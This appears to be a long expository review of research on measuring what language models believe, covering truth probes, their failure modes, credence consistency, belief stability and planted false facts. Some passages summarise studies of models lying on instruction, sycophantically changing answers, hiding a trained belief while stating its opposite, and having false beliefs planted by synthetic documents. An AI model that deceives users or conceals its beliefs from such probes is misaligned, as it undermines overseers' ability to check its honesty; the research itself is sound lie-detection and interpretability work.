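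[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could make the first zero by always giving 0.5. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, whereas 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the questions. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for a linear probe trained with labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, CCS stayed above 80%. This looked like evidence that the model had knowledge separate from what it wrote.

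But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't single out knowledge. The questions can be divided into two groups in any way. If the probe gives *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 for every question in the first group, and the reverse for the second, both terms of the loss are zero for every pair, so the loss is as low as it can be. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could produce these outputs, so the paper also reports experiments.

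In one experiment, researchers randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts that asked the model Chinchilla whether a film review was positive. CCS dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews, and many of its probes learned to identify the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt included the randomly chosen opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

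A third experiment made Alice's opinion less obvious. The prompt showed her classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she dislikes capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies, and the others mostly gave the right ones. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so the same model, data and method produced two conflicting descriptions of what the model believed.

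Levinstein and Herrmann ran CCS on simple facts and their negations. The probes achieved a low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate, usually because they had learned which sentences contained a negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the underlying problem. Subtracting the averages is meant to remove the most prominent difference between the paired texts, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge either.

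CCS would be a poor guide to degrees of belief even if it found the right direction. Its loss is 0.16 when a statement and its negation score 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.0001 when they score 0.99 and 0.01, so training pushes the scores towards 0 and 1 however confident the model is.

### Four requirements

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude from these failures that researchers need a better account of what they are looking for. A belief-like representation should be accurate, coherent, uniform and used:

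| Requirement | What must hold | What it excludes | What could still meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about settled questions that the model should be able to answer | A signal too unreliable to explain the model's successes | "True and accepted by scientists" |
| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, and survives rewording | A signal that changes with the phrasing | "Most Westerners believe this" |
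| Uniformity | The same method of decoding works for every subject | A separate code for each subject | A general signal that the model ignores |
| Use | The model relies on it, as it would on a belief, to produce its output | Information that has no effect | A belief-like signal that works for only one subject |

Accuracy can only be tested on uncontroversial sentences, which rules out most of philosophy, economics and predictions about the future. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of accurate ones, but reasonableness is harder to test and explains less of a model's success. They allow an exception for models trained on special data. For example, the model whose training text swapped "Toronto" and "Ottawa" could have reasonable but inaccurate beliefs.

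Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to 1. A probe should also give the same result for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup".

Uniformity is partly a convenience for researchers. A model could track the truth differently in every subject, but then a probe trained on statements about cities would not detect the model's beliefs about job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single representation of them.

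It is hardest to check whether a model uses the information a probe recovers. If a researcher changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". It is less clear what should happen when she changes a belief, since an honest model and a deceptive one would use the same belief differently.

Each requirement is a matter of degree because the tests have no natural pass mark. One signal might be 95% accurate and another 90%, or one might work for seven subjects and another for six. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent, so demanding perfection would exclude people too. The four requirements can also favour different signals, since one signal may be more uniform while another has more influence on the output. Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how to weigh the requirements against each other, and there may be no single right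 way.

### True, false or neither

A probe with only two labels must classify every sentence as true or false, even one like "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which mentions two invented places. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) adds a third label, "neither". The paper counts a sentence as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, as false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and as neither if the support falls short in both cases.

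They also object to always reading the last token. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", there is nothing to be true or false until "Latvia" arrives, and the model might not carry the signal on to the full stop. Their method, sAwMIL, therefore starts with the activations for every token:

1. For each label, it fits a first classifier that looks for the few tokens that distinguish sentences with that label from the rest.
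2. It keeps the highest-scoring tokens from the part of the sentence where the claim is complete, such as "Latvia".
3. It trains a new linear classifier on those tokens.

The method then converts the scores of the three classifiers into three probabilities that add up to 1. Next, *conformal prediction* uses spare labelled sentences to replace the single label with a set of labels. The set can be {true}, or {true, neither} if the evidence is unclear. Researchers can choose how often it must contain the correct label, say 90% of the time.

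Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 models on sentences about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They report that common probes don't find a reliable truth direction that carries over to other data, and sometimes do worse than asking the model. They also found that the signals for truth and falsehood weren't symmetric, and that there was a separate signal for sentences that were neither true nor false.

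The third label improves coverage, because a description can now include sentences on which the model has no view. But the "neither" sentences contain made-up names, so the probe might be detecting unfamiliar words rather than the lack of a view. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, use the same probe with both made-up places and familiar fictional ones, such as Bikini Bottom.

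The guarantee concerns only the labels that researchers gave the sentences, and Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a model may have learned something different. A false sentence about Bissau, for example, might mention a city that the model has never encountered. If so, the right description of the model is "neither", but "false" is still the correct label under the guarantee.

In grain, the three labels are no finer than "believes", "disbelieves" and "suspends judgement".

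### Carrying a probe to new cases

By 2025, studies of linear probes seemed to conflict over whether models have a general truth signal. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on a set of exam questions than probes trained on those questions, which suggests a general signal. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) compared the directions of probes trained on separate tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Probes transferred between tasks that required recalling facts, but not between tasks whose directions were far apart.

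Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that both findings can be right because models have general and specific directions side by side. They tested Llama 3.3 70B on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of truth, and transferred well to the other four. But these probes managed only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying:

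- In *sycophantic* lying, the model changed its answer to an exam question after a user who claimed to be an expert stated a different one.
- In *expectation-inverted* lying, the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so true statements counted as lies.

A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything. The earlier failures therefore showed only that training on one kind of truth didn't find a general direction, not that none existed.

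The sycophancy result depends on the researchers' choice to treat the model's first answer as its true belief. But someone who changes her answer after hearing from a mathematician with a PhD may have changed her mind. If the model sometimes changed its mind too, a probe that marked the new answer as sincere would be right, and the test would count it as a mistake.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that any single direction is the truth direction. After finding a general direction, the researchers removed it from the activations and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this several times, and each of the first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, worked well across all the domains. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify calling one of the five the model's belief and the others copies.

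The general direction also did worse in interventions. On factual questions put to the smaller Llama 8B, pushing along domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong answer's by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it mixed factual truth with sycophancy. Still, the signal that best met Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity requirement was not the one that best met their use requirement.

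Probes can also become less accurate when statements are reworded. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, negations, unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. On simple statements in their original form, Llama 3.1 8B gave an AUROC of at least 0.96 with every method they tried. The score fell steadily as the model assigned the text lower probability, and all ten models they tested showed the same pattern.

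Because the researchers trained a fresh probe on each altered set, the drop shows that true and false sentences had become harder to tell apart in the activations, not just that a probe failed to transfer. They conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow. But a model may sometimes fail to recognise a garbled sentence as one it has a view about, as a person might. Either way, a probe reading describes the model's response to a proposition in a particular wording, and an observer needs more evidence to leave the wording out of the description.

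A probe can't simply be moved from one model to another, because its weights fit the activations of one network. Researchers retrain it on the new model and test whether the method still works. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, did this for 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, using two kinds of activation probe and two other detectors. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better on more capable models. Cooney also tested 13 models trained to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite, and the probes performed much worse on them.

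### Rival explanations of the same data

The failures have a common form. If "the model takes this to be true" and "most people believe this" apply to exactly the same sentences in an experiment, any probe that predicts the first predicts the second equally well, however high its score. To separate the two, a researcher needs sentences on which they differ.

Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen such rivals, and later experiments add more:

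| What the probe might be detecting | Data that can't rule it out | A test that could |
|---|---|---|
| True and not negated | Affirmative sentences only | Negated sentences |
| Widely believed | Familiar, settled facts | Truths that most people get wrong |
| What a character believes | Texts in which the character is right | Right and wrong answers from a character with false beliefs |
| Agreement with the user | Conversations in which the user is right | Users who state wrong answers |
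| Two matching words | Prompts that repeat "positive" or "negative" | The same opinion in other words |
| Familiar names | Real places against invented ones | Famous fictional places |
| Truth, but in a form the model doesn't use | Any set of sentences, without intervention | An intervention along *w* |

The "matching words" reading comes from Farquhar and colleagues, who admit that it explains their first Alice experiment as well as "Alice's opinion" does. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) later ran this kind of test on 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when comparing right and wrong answers from the same character.

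Some tests can't show on their own whether a probe tracks what a model believes. Suppose a probe gives a low score to a truth that most people get wrong. The probe might be tracking popular opinion, or the model might share the popular mistake. To tell these apart, the researcher needs to know what the model believes about that sentence, which is what the probe was supposed to measure. Cooney tried to avoid this circularity with his trained models, whose hidden beliefs he checked by reading the reasoning they wrote before answering. A detector given the same reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but he warns that this is partly because his check favoured beliefs that appear in the reasoning.

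Interventions have a similar limit. If "true" and "widely believed" lie along nearly the same direction, pushing along *w* changes both. If the output changes as expected, that shows the model uses something in that direction, but not which of the two it uses.

More varied data can eliminate these rivals one at a time, which makes probes trained on it more trustworthy. No finite set of sentences eliminates every rival, but the same is true of any scientific measurement, and many of the remaining rivals will be too contrived to take seriously.

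The exact number a probe gives is harder to defend. Doubling both *w* and *b* in the two-entry probe leaves its classifications and ranking of sentences unchanged, so its accuracy and AUROC stay the same. But the sentence that scored 0.88 now scores 0.98. Training usually chooses between such probes by how well their scores fit labels that are all 0 or 1. As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note, a score of 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or just that the probe is weak.

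A researcher could train a probe on sentences about coins with known biases, so that an output of 0.03 meant "as likely as heads on a coin with bias 0.03". She could check the probe's outputs on these sentences against the biases, but she would have to assume that the scale also holds for sentences about clovers, because nobody has a list of the model's actual credences in those sentences.

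## Do separate measurements of a model agree on what it believes?

Researchers have no list of a model's actual credences, so they can't check a measurement of belief against the right answer, but they can check measurements against each other. They can record the probabilities the model states, the decisions it makes, and whether it keeps or drops a claim when someone disagrees, and they can read its activations with a probe. If all of these depended on a single degree of belief, researchers could predict some of them from the others.

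### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder tested this idea on nine models, from small ones such as Gemma 3 4B to much stronger ones such as GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to guess yes-or-no facts in three subjects. In the medical cases, the model reads a short patient profile from an American health survey and judges whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the social cases, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who the hidden werewolves are, and judges whether a certain player is a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it reads the materials from a survey experiment and judges whether the average result was higher in condition A than in condition B.

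Each subject has 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 outputs per case. Three are judgements of likelihood: a number from 0 to 1, a choice between five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a choice between five ranges. The other 13 are decisions. One is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 use three framings at four levels of risk. At one level, for example, the model has to

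- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%,
- accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise, and
- decide about screening when missing a sick patient costs four times as much as screening a healthy one.

With a credence of *p*, the bet is worth 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 20%. The penalties imply the same threshold, so a model that maximises its expected score should treat all three alike. The other levels correspond to thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

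Smolin and Wilder assume that all 16 answers about a case depend on one hidden number between 0 and 1, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Any variation left once *z* is fixed is independent noise, so *z* has to account for everything the answers have in common. A higher *z* also has to make each "yes" more likely. Without such restrictions the test would be too easy to pass, because one number with enough decimal places could encode any list of answers.

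For a decision, let *q* be the probability that the model says "yes". The equation is

log[*q* / (1 − *q*)] = α + β log[*z* / (1 − *z*)],

where α and β are constants for each kind of decision and β is positive. Together they fix the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no", and β fixes how sharply it switches. Suppose the switch comes at *z* = 0.25 and β is 2. Then *q* is 0.1 when *z* is 0.1, and 0.9 when *z* is 0.5. A much larger β would give almost a step. A similar equation covers the five-way choices, and the probability that the model states varies around an average of *z*.

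Smolin and Wilder estimated the constants from about two thirds of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three judgements of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, or estimated it from the decisions and predicted the judgements.

This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers (*R*²) and had concordances of about 0.8 to 0.95. *Concordance* is the proportion of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. Weaker models scored much lower, and scores broadly rose with general capability. The analysis leaves out any case in which software could not parse all 16 answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but almost none for the strongest models, so the results for some weak models cover only their more clearly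 formatted answers.

In a harder test, Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions on kinds of question that the equations had not been fitted to. They wrote a version in which a decision depends on how far *z* is above the threshold in the instructions, with the same two constants for every framing. They fitted it to two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with subjects, and finally changed both at once. For the most capable models, the AUROC stayed close to 1 and *R*² was roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were far less accurate than the original ones, so an observer would need to have seen a weak model answer the same kind of question to predict its decisions.

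Giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions for any model in any subject, and neither did replacing the simple equation with a more flexible curve. The 16 answers therefore show no sign of a second quantity. But they all concern a single yes-or-no fact, which leaves little for a second quantity to explain.

### Statements and decisions on one scale

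An observer may not need all 16 answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave more than 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured by how far concordance exceeds 0.5. If the other answers together gave a concordance of 0.9, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

Stated probabilities can rank cases correctly and still be on the wrong scale, as they would if a model always stated half the probability on which it acted. Smolin and Wilder therefore estimated the value of *z* at which a model switches from "no" to "yes" and compared it with the threshold in the instructions. In the three examples they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra switched close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B followed the instructions less closely and had thresholds that depended on the framing. Models often needed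 a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent instruction. This may not be irrational, since a risk-averse agent would do the same.

Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models can also have degrees of belief, because their answers still rise and fall together, but that they may not hold them as probabilities. Weaker models seem to be inconsistent in much the same way as the model in the invented clover example. The strongest model is much more consistent, but the experiment's lowest threshold was 5%, far above any sensible credence in finding a four-leaf clover.

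The prompts may produce some of this agreement. Each includes an instruction to reason before answering, so a capable model can estimate a probability, compare it with the threshold and answer accordingly. In that case, *z* would summarise a calculation that the model repeats in each conversation, and there might be no standing belief about the patient for *z* to measure, since the model has presumably never encountered this patient before.

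### One case, several conversations

Because separate prompts produce the 16 answers, *z* describes what separate conversations about a case have in common. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations differ. They asked Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 to reason about each of 30 cases per subject, without asking for a number. They collected five passages of reasoning per case, then continued each passage five times by asking for a probability. Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variation in the stated probabilities for a case.

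They also collected 20 passages per case and asked for all 16 outputs after each one. They then predicted the answers that followed one passage from other answers that followed either the same passage or a different passage about the same case. Answers from a different passage still gave useful predictions, but answers from the same passage usually gave better ones, sometimes by a lot.

The patient is the same in both comparisons, so the extra accuracy has to come from something that arose in the conversation. This helps answer an objection to the whole approach, that *z* only records how ill a patient looks on paper, which any careful reader of the profile could estimate without knowing anything about the model. The result also bears on whether beliefs belong to the model or to one instance of it. Instances with the same weights share enough to help predict each other, but an observer predicting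 a particular conversation should use evidence from it.

### How a belief holds up beside others

Smolin and Wilder's prompts ask about one fact at a time. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, ask what happens to a belief when the model considers it together with something else. They start from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that a belief should stay probable enough on the supposition of anything the believer doesn't reject. Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing. Dies and colleagues instead count how many suppositions the belief survives. If *t* is the threshold for belief, the *graded stability* of a believed proposition P is

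(number of propositions *x* for which Pr(P | *x*) > *t*) / (number of propositions *x*),

where *x* ranges over everything else that the model either believes or leaves open, and Pr(P | *x*) is its credence in P on the supposition that *x* is true.

The paper's example compares "Paris is in France" with "Oslo is in Norway". Suppose a model gives both a probability of 0.9 but also leaves open that Oslo is in Sweden. Let the threshold be 0.5, and let the other probabilities be these invented ones:

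| Supposition | Paris is in France | Oslo is in Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | – | 0.90 |
| Oslo is in Norway | 0.90 | – |
| Oslo is in Sweden | 0.88 | 0.20 |
| Lima is in Peru | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Norminsk is in Jamoates (both invented) | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The belief about Paris survives all four suppositions, so its stability is 1. The belief about Oslo survives three, so its stability is 0.75.

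Dies and colleagues measured stability in 12 models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, using sentences about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They sorted the sentences with Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's three-way probe, counting "true" as belief, "false" as disbelief and "neither" as suspended judgement.

The method makes several assumptions about what counts as a belief, including how probable a sentence must be. It sets the threshold *t* at the lowest probability of "true" that the probe gives to any sentence it labels true. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, *t* can be little more than a third. One borderline sentence therefore determines the threshold for all the others. If a slightly different probe labelled that sentence "neither", the threshold would rise and some stability scores would probably fall.

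Another choice is what counts as a conditional belief. A second probe reads sentences of the form "Given *x*, P". In its training data, such a sentence has the same label as P when *x* is labeled "true" or "neither", and the label "neither" when *x* is false. These labels depend only on the truth of *x* and of P, so the probe isn't trained on whether *x* is evidence for or against P. A low score could mean that *x* would undermine the belief, or that the probe treats *x* itself as doubtful. The formula also gives every supposition the same weight, even irrelevant ones.

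The typical model's average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for words. Dies and colleagues then used a flexible curve to predict each belief's stability from its own probability. The median *R*² was 0.46 for cities, 0.39 for medicines and 0.47 for words, so the curve typically left more than half of the variation in stability unexplained. Part of the remainder was systematic, since beliefs that were unusually stable or fragile for their probability in one model tended to be so in others. The median correlations between pairs of models were between 0.23 and 0.31, and 99% of pairs had a positive correlation. But all the models read the same sentences and had the same kind of probe, which may explain part of the pattern.

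The readings for P, for *x* and for "Given *x*, P" should also fit together. In the version of probability theory that Dies and colleagues use, this requires four conditions, one of which is that "Given *x*, P" can't be more probable than P. For every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs met all four conditions exactly. Most came close. Making the readings coherent typically required an adjustment of 0.015 per number for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. But even a small adjustment can matter, because stability depends on which side of the threshold a number falls. If the readings were exactly coherent, the belief with the lowest probability would always have a stability of 0, because its own probability is the threshold and no supposition could raise it.

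To see whether stability matters for behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had nearly the same probability but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They averaged the absolute changes in the probability of the model's first answer across the three challenges. If that probability went from 0.95 to 0.80, then 0.85, then 0.70, the average change would be (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15)/3, or about 0.12.

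The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians of 0.011 for cities, 0.026 for medicines and 0.022 for words. In 24 of the 36 combinations, the 95% confidence interval included zero. Movement towards the first answer also counts, so a model that grew more confident when challenged would seem less settled. The experiment somewhat supports the idea that stability matters in conversation, but an observer couldn't use it to predict how a particular model would respond to a particular challenge.

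An earlier comparison seemed to show a much larger gap between probes and behaviour. In their 2025 study of 21 models, Dies and colleagues tested how treating claims about made-up things as true affects beliefs in ordinary truths. In the behavioural version, the prompt began with 100 such claims and then asked whether an ordinary statement was true, false or neither. The typical model stopped accepting just over half of the truths about cities that it had previously accepted, and between 49% and 67% of those about word meanings. In the probe version, the researchers labelled the made-up claims as true and retrained the probe. The retrained probe stopped accepting less than 2% of the truths about cities and less than 8% of those about word meanings.

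These results don't show that the models privately kept the beliefs they stopped expressing. Both versions use the same made-up claims, but the prompt changes the model's activations when it reads the ordinary statement, while relabelling the training data changes only the probe.

### Playing a character

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, compared probes and behaviour in models that played people from the past. They used 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

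Sturgeon and colleagues made the models adopt the characters in several ways. Some models received a description of the character or a series of biographical questions and answers in the prompt. Others went through *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model) on 300 answers in the character's voice. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, trains the model to prefer responses that fit a written account of the character's outlook and then to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included models with *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful material such as bad medical advice leads to bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

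They put the probe's scores on a scale where the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. They also gave the model a false claim as its own earlier statement and tested whether it defended the claim when told that many experts disagree, and whether it relied on the claim when answering a related question. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
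|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The fine-tuned models gave answers that fitted the character's identity 98% of the time, but they seldom defended the character's false beliefs when challenged, and the probe's scores hardly changed. They often withdrew a claim while staying in character. They did defend 65% of the statements that were both true and acceptable to the character, so they weren't simply giving way to every challenge.

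The other two methods rank differently on the probe and the behavioural tests. Models with Open Character Training defended slightly more of their false claims than the misaligned models did, although their probe scores rose less than half as much. But the misaligned models were tested on different statements. Their probe result comes from statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities, while their behavioural results cover 13 categories, including neutral ones, so the table can't show which method instils belief more deeply in general.

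Sturgeon and colleagues also compared the measures one statement at a time. The models defended about 7% of the statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below the average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The relationship held for 14 of the 15 characters, but the average correlation was only 0.21, which means the probe score accounts for about 4% of the variation in which statements a model defends.

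Probe results depend on which probe researchers use, because training can change a model's truth direction. After Open Character Training, a retrained probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not. In conversation, the models denied such truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before training, which supports the retrained probe in this case.

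### Facts planted on purpose

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and then check whether the measurements detect it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The least plausible, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent, contradicted basic knowledge. Others were subtle technical errors or false reports of recent events, some dated after the model's training data ended.

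They compared three ways of planting a fact. They wrote 20 persuasive prompts and used the one that worked best, edited the weights directly, or fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then measured what they call *belief depth*, which has three parts:

1. *Generality* is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks. A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F should write code for a smart oven accordingly, and should allow for hotter ovens when it estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
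2. *Robustness* is whether the belief survives scrutiny, including a four-turn debate with another model that argues against it.
3. *Internal representation* is whether the activations for the planted fact resemble those for ordinary truths.

Editing the weights did poorly on every test. Prompting did well on generality, and an ordinary truth probe mostly classified the prompted facts as true and the facts they replaced as false. But the prompted models often abandoned the prompted facts in debate. The probe and the generality tasks are therefore evidence that these models believed what the prompt told them, while the debate is evidence that they didn't.

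The documents produced beliefs that mostly passed all three kinds of test, except when the fact was wildly implausible. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a separate test on Qwen3 32B. But the model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems and still identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text. Its responses to these two tasks support different answers about whether it believes the law.

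Slocum and colleagues then ran a harder test, planting 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and adding 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for every topic. The probe told most of the planted falsehoods from truths, but it missed all the false events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before. Detecting a planted fact doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was.

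Prompting changed the probe's result here but hardly moved its scores in the role-play experiment. Slocum and colleagues counted how often the probe favored the planted answer over the real one, while Sturgeon and colleagues measured how far a score moved. The prompts also had different purposes. One kind was meant to convince the model of a fact, and the other to make it speak as Darwin would, which a model could do without changing any of its beliefs.

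In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact placed before each document, and tested it on new facts. Their *belief rate* is the proportion of answers in which the model acts on the fact without naming the prompt as its source. It rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.86 after training on 10,000 facts.

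The condition about naming the source makes a large difference. In a smaller experiment, the original model acted on the new fact in 30% of its answers, but it did so without citing the prompt in only 8%. A person who says "I read in the paper that the bridge is closed" may well believe that it is closed, but under this condition a model that answers this way is counted as not believing it.

Sutradhar and Roger also used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words those activations make more likely, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". These words were rare when the trained model answered on the basis of a false fact, about as rare as in a model fine-tuned on documents about that fact alone. By this measure, the trained model believed the facts just as much, but it gave them up more easily when a user pushed back.

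They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired kind of answer, to discourage any mention of the prompt. The belief rate rose again, but Sutradhar and Roger point out that the model may have learned to stop mentioning the prompt without believing the fact any more than before. A good score on a measure is much weaker evidence of belief once training has targeted that measure.

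### Good prediction and a uniquely correct credence

One number can predict a capable model's decisions but reveal little about how stable its beliefs are, because the studies measure different things. Suppose two models both give "Oslo is in Norway" a probability of 0.9 and follow instructions perfectly. Both would state 0.9, accept the same bets and act on the same thresholds, so *z* would be 0.9 for each. Their beliefs would still differ in stability if only one of them left open that Oslo is in Sweden. Smolin and Wilder's 16 outputs couldn't reveal this difference, because none of them measures what the model would think on the supposition that something else is true.

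The *R*² values from the two studies aren't directly comparable either. Smolin and Wilder included both likely and unlikely cases, which makes the answers easier to predict. Dies and colleagues looked only at statements that the probe had already classified as beliefs, and a narrower range of probabilities usually lowers *R*². Dies and colleagues also took their probabilities from a probe, while Smolin and Wilder took theirs from what models wrote. Neither study tests whether a probe's number matches *z* for the same case.

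Predicting a model's decisions well also doesn't determine which number is its credence. Suppose we square the odds of each *z*, so that a *z* of 0.25 (odds of 1 to 3) becomes 0.1 (odds of 1 to 9). If we also halve β, the equation for decisions gives exactly the same predictions, so we can't tell from the decisions whether the right number is 0.25 or 0.1. Smolin and Wilder choose one number by requiring *z* to equal the average probability that the model would state.

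This is little more than a convention for a weak model, but there is evidence for it in GPT-5.6 Terra, which also switches its decisions close to the instructed thresholds on that scale. If we replaced 0.25 with 0.1, the model would appear to ignore its instructions. The agreement makes some scales much more natural than others, but it holds only approximately and at four thresholds, so it can't justify choosing 0.25 over 0.2501.

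The equations also assume that every case has an exact *z*. If a model's attitude were vague, as Rinard thinks your attitude to the clover is, the noise terms would absorb the vagueness and the predictions could be just as good. So the success of the predictions doesn't count against her view. Dies and colleagues treat their own numbers as estimates of a model's support for a statement, not as observations of "a uniquely defined latent credence distribution".

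The results do support less exact descriptions. Suppose a model follows its instructions, and reliably recommends screening a patient when the threshold is 20% and not screening when it is 33.3%. An observer could then give [0.2, 0.333] as an accurate interval in Rinard's minimal sense, where an interval only excludes the numbers outside it. None of these authors makes this connection, but the interval requires only the agreement that Smolin and Wilder found in the strongest model, not an exact *z*.

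## Can everything a model believes be listed?

An interval such as [0.2, 0.333] describes a model's attitude to one patient's illness. A description with complete coverage would also include its attitudes to every other patient, to geography, to the user and to anything else it has a view about. Chalmers calls compiling such a record *thought logging*. A thought logger would keep solving the computational version of Lewis's problem while an AI system operates, producing a running list of what the system believes, wants and intends.

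His sample log is for a system playing chess. In slightly different words, it reads:

| Attitude | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win this game |
| Judgement (credence 0.8) | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 |

David Lewis suggested a format for such entries in his 1974 paper about Karl. An entry records whether Karl believes or desires something, how strongly, and when. It also includes a sentence that expresses the proposition, the language of the sentence (ours or Karl's), and the context, since "it is raining here" expresses different propositions in different places. Lewis hoped to analyse all other attitudes in terms of belief and desire. If that analysis fails, Chalmers would add other attitudes, such as supposing something for the sake of argument. He would also like a log to link each attitude to the earlier ones that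 led to it, because an employer would need those links to check the hiring model's reasons.

Lewis's format has a blank for a degree. An interval in Rinard's minimal sense could fill this blank just as well as the exact number it seems to call for, although neither Lewis nor Chalmers suggests using one. So engineers could start a log without first settling how precise its entries can be.

### Too many beliefs

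Chalmers thinks a full log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible, because the system may have infinitely many. If it believes Paris is in France, it arguably also believes every "or" sentence that follows from this, such as "Paris is in France or pigs can fly".

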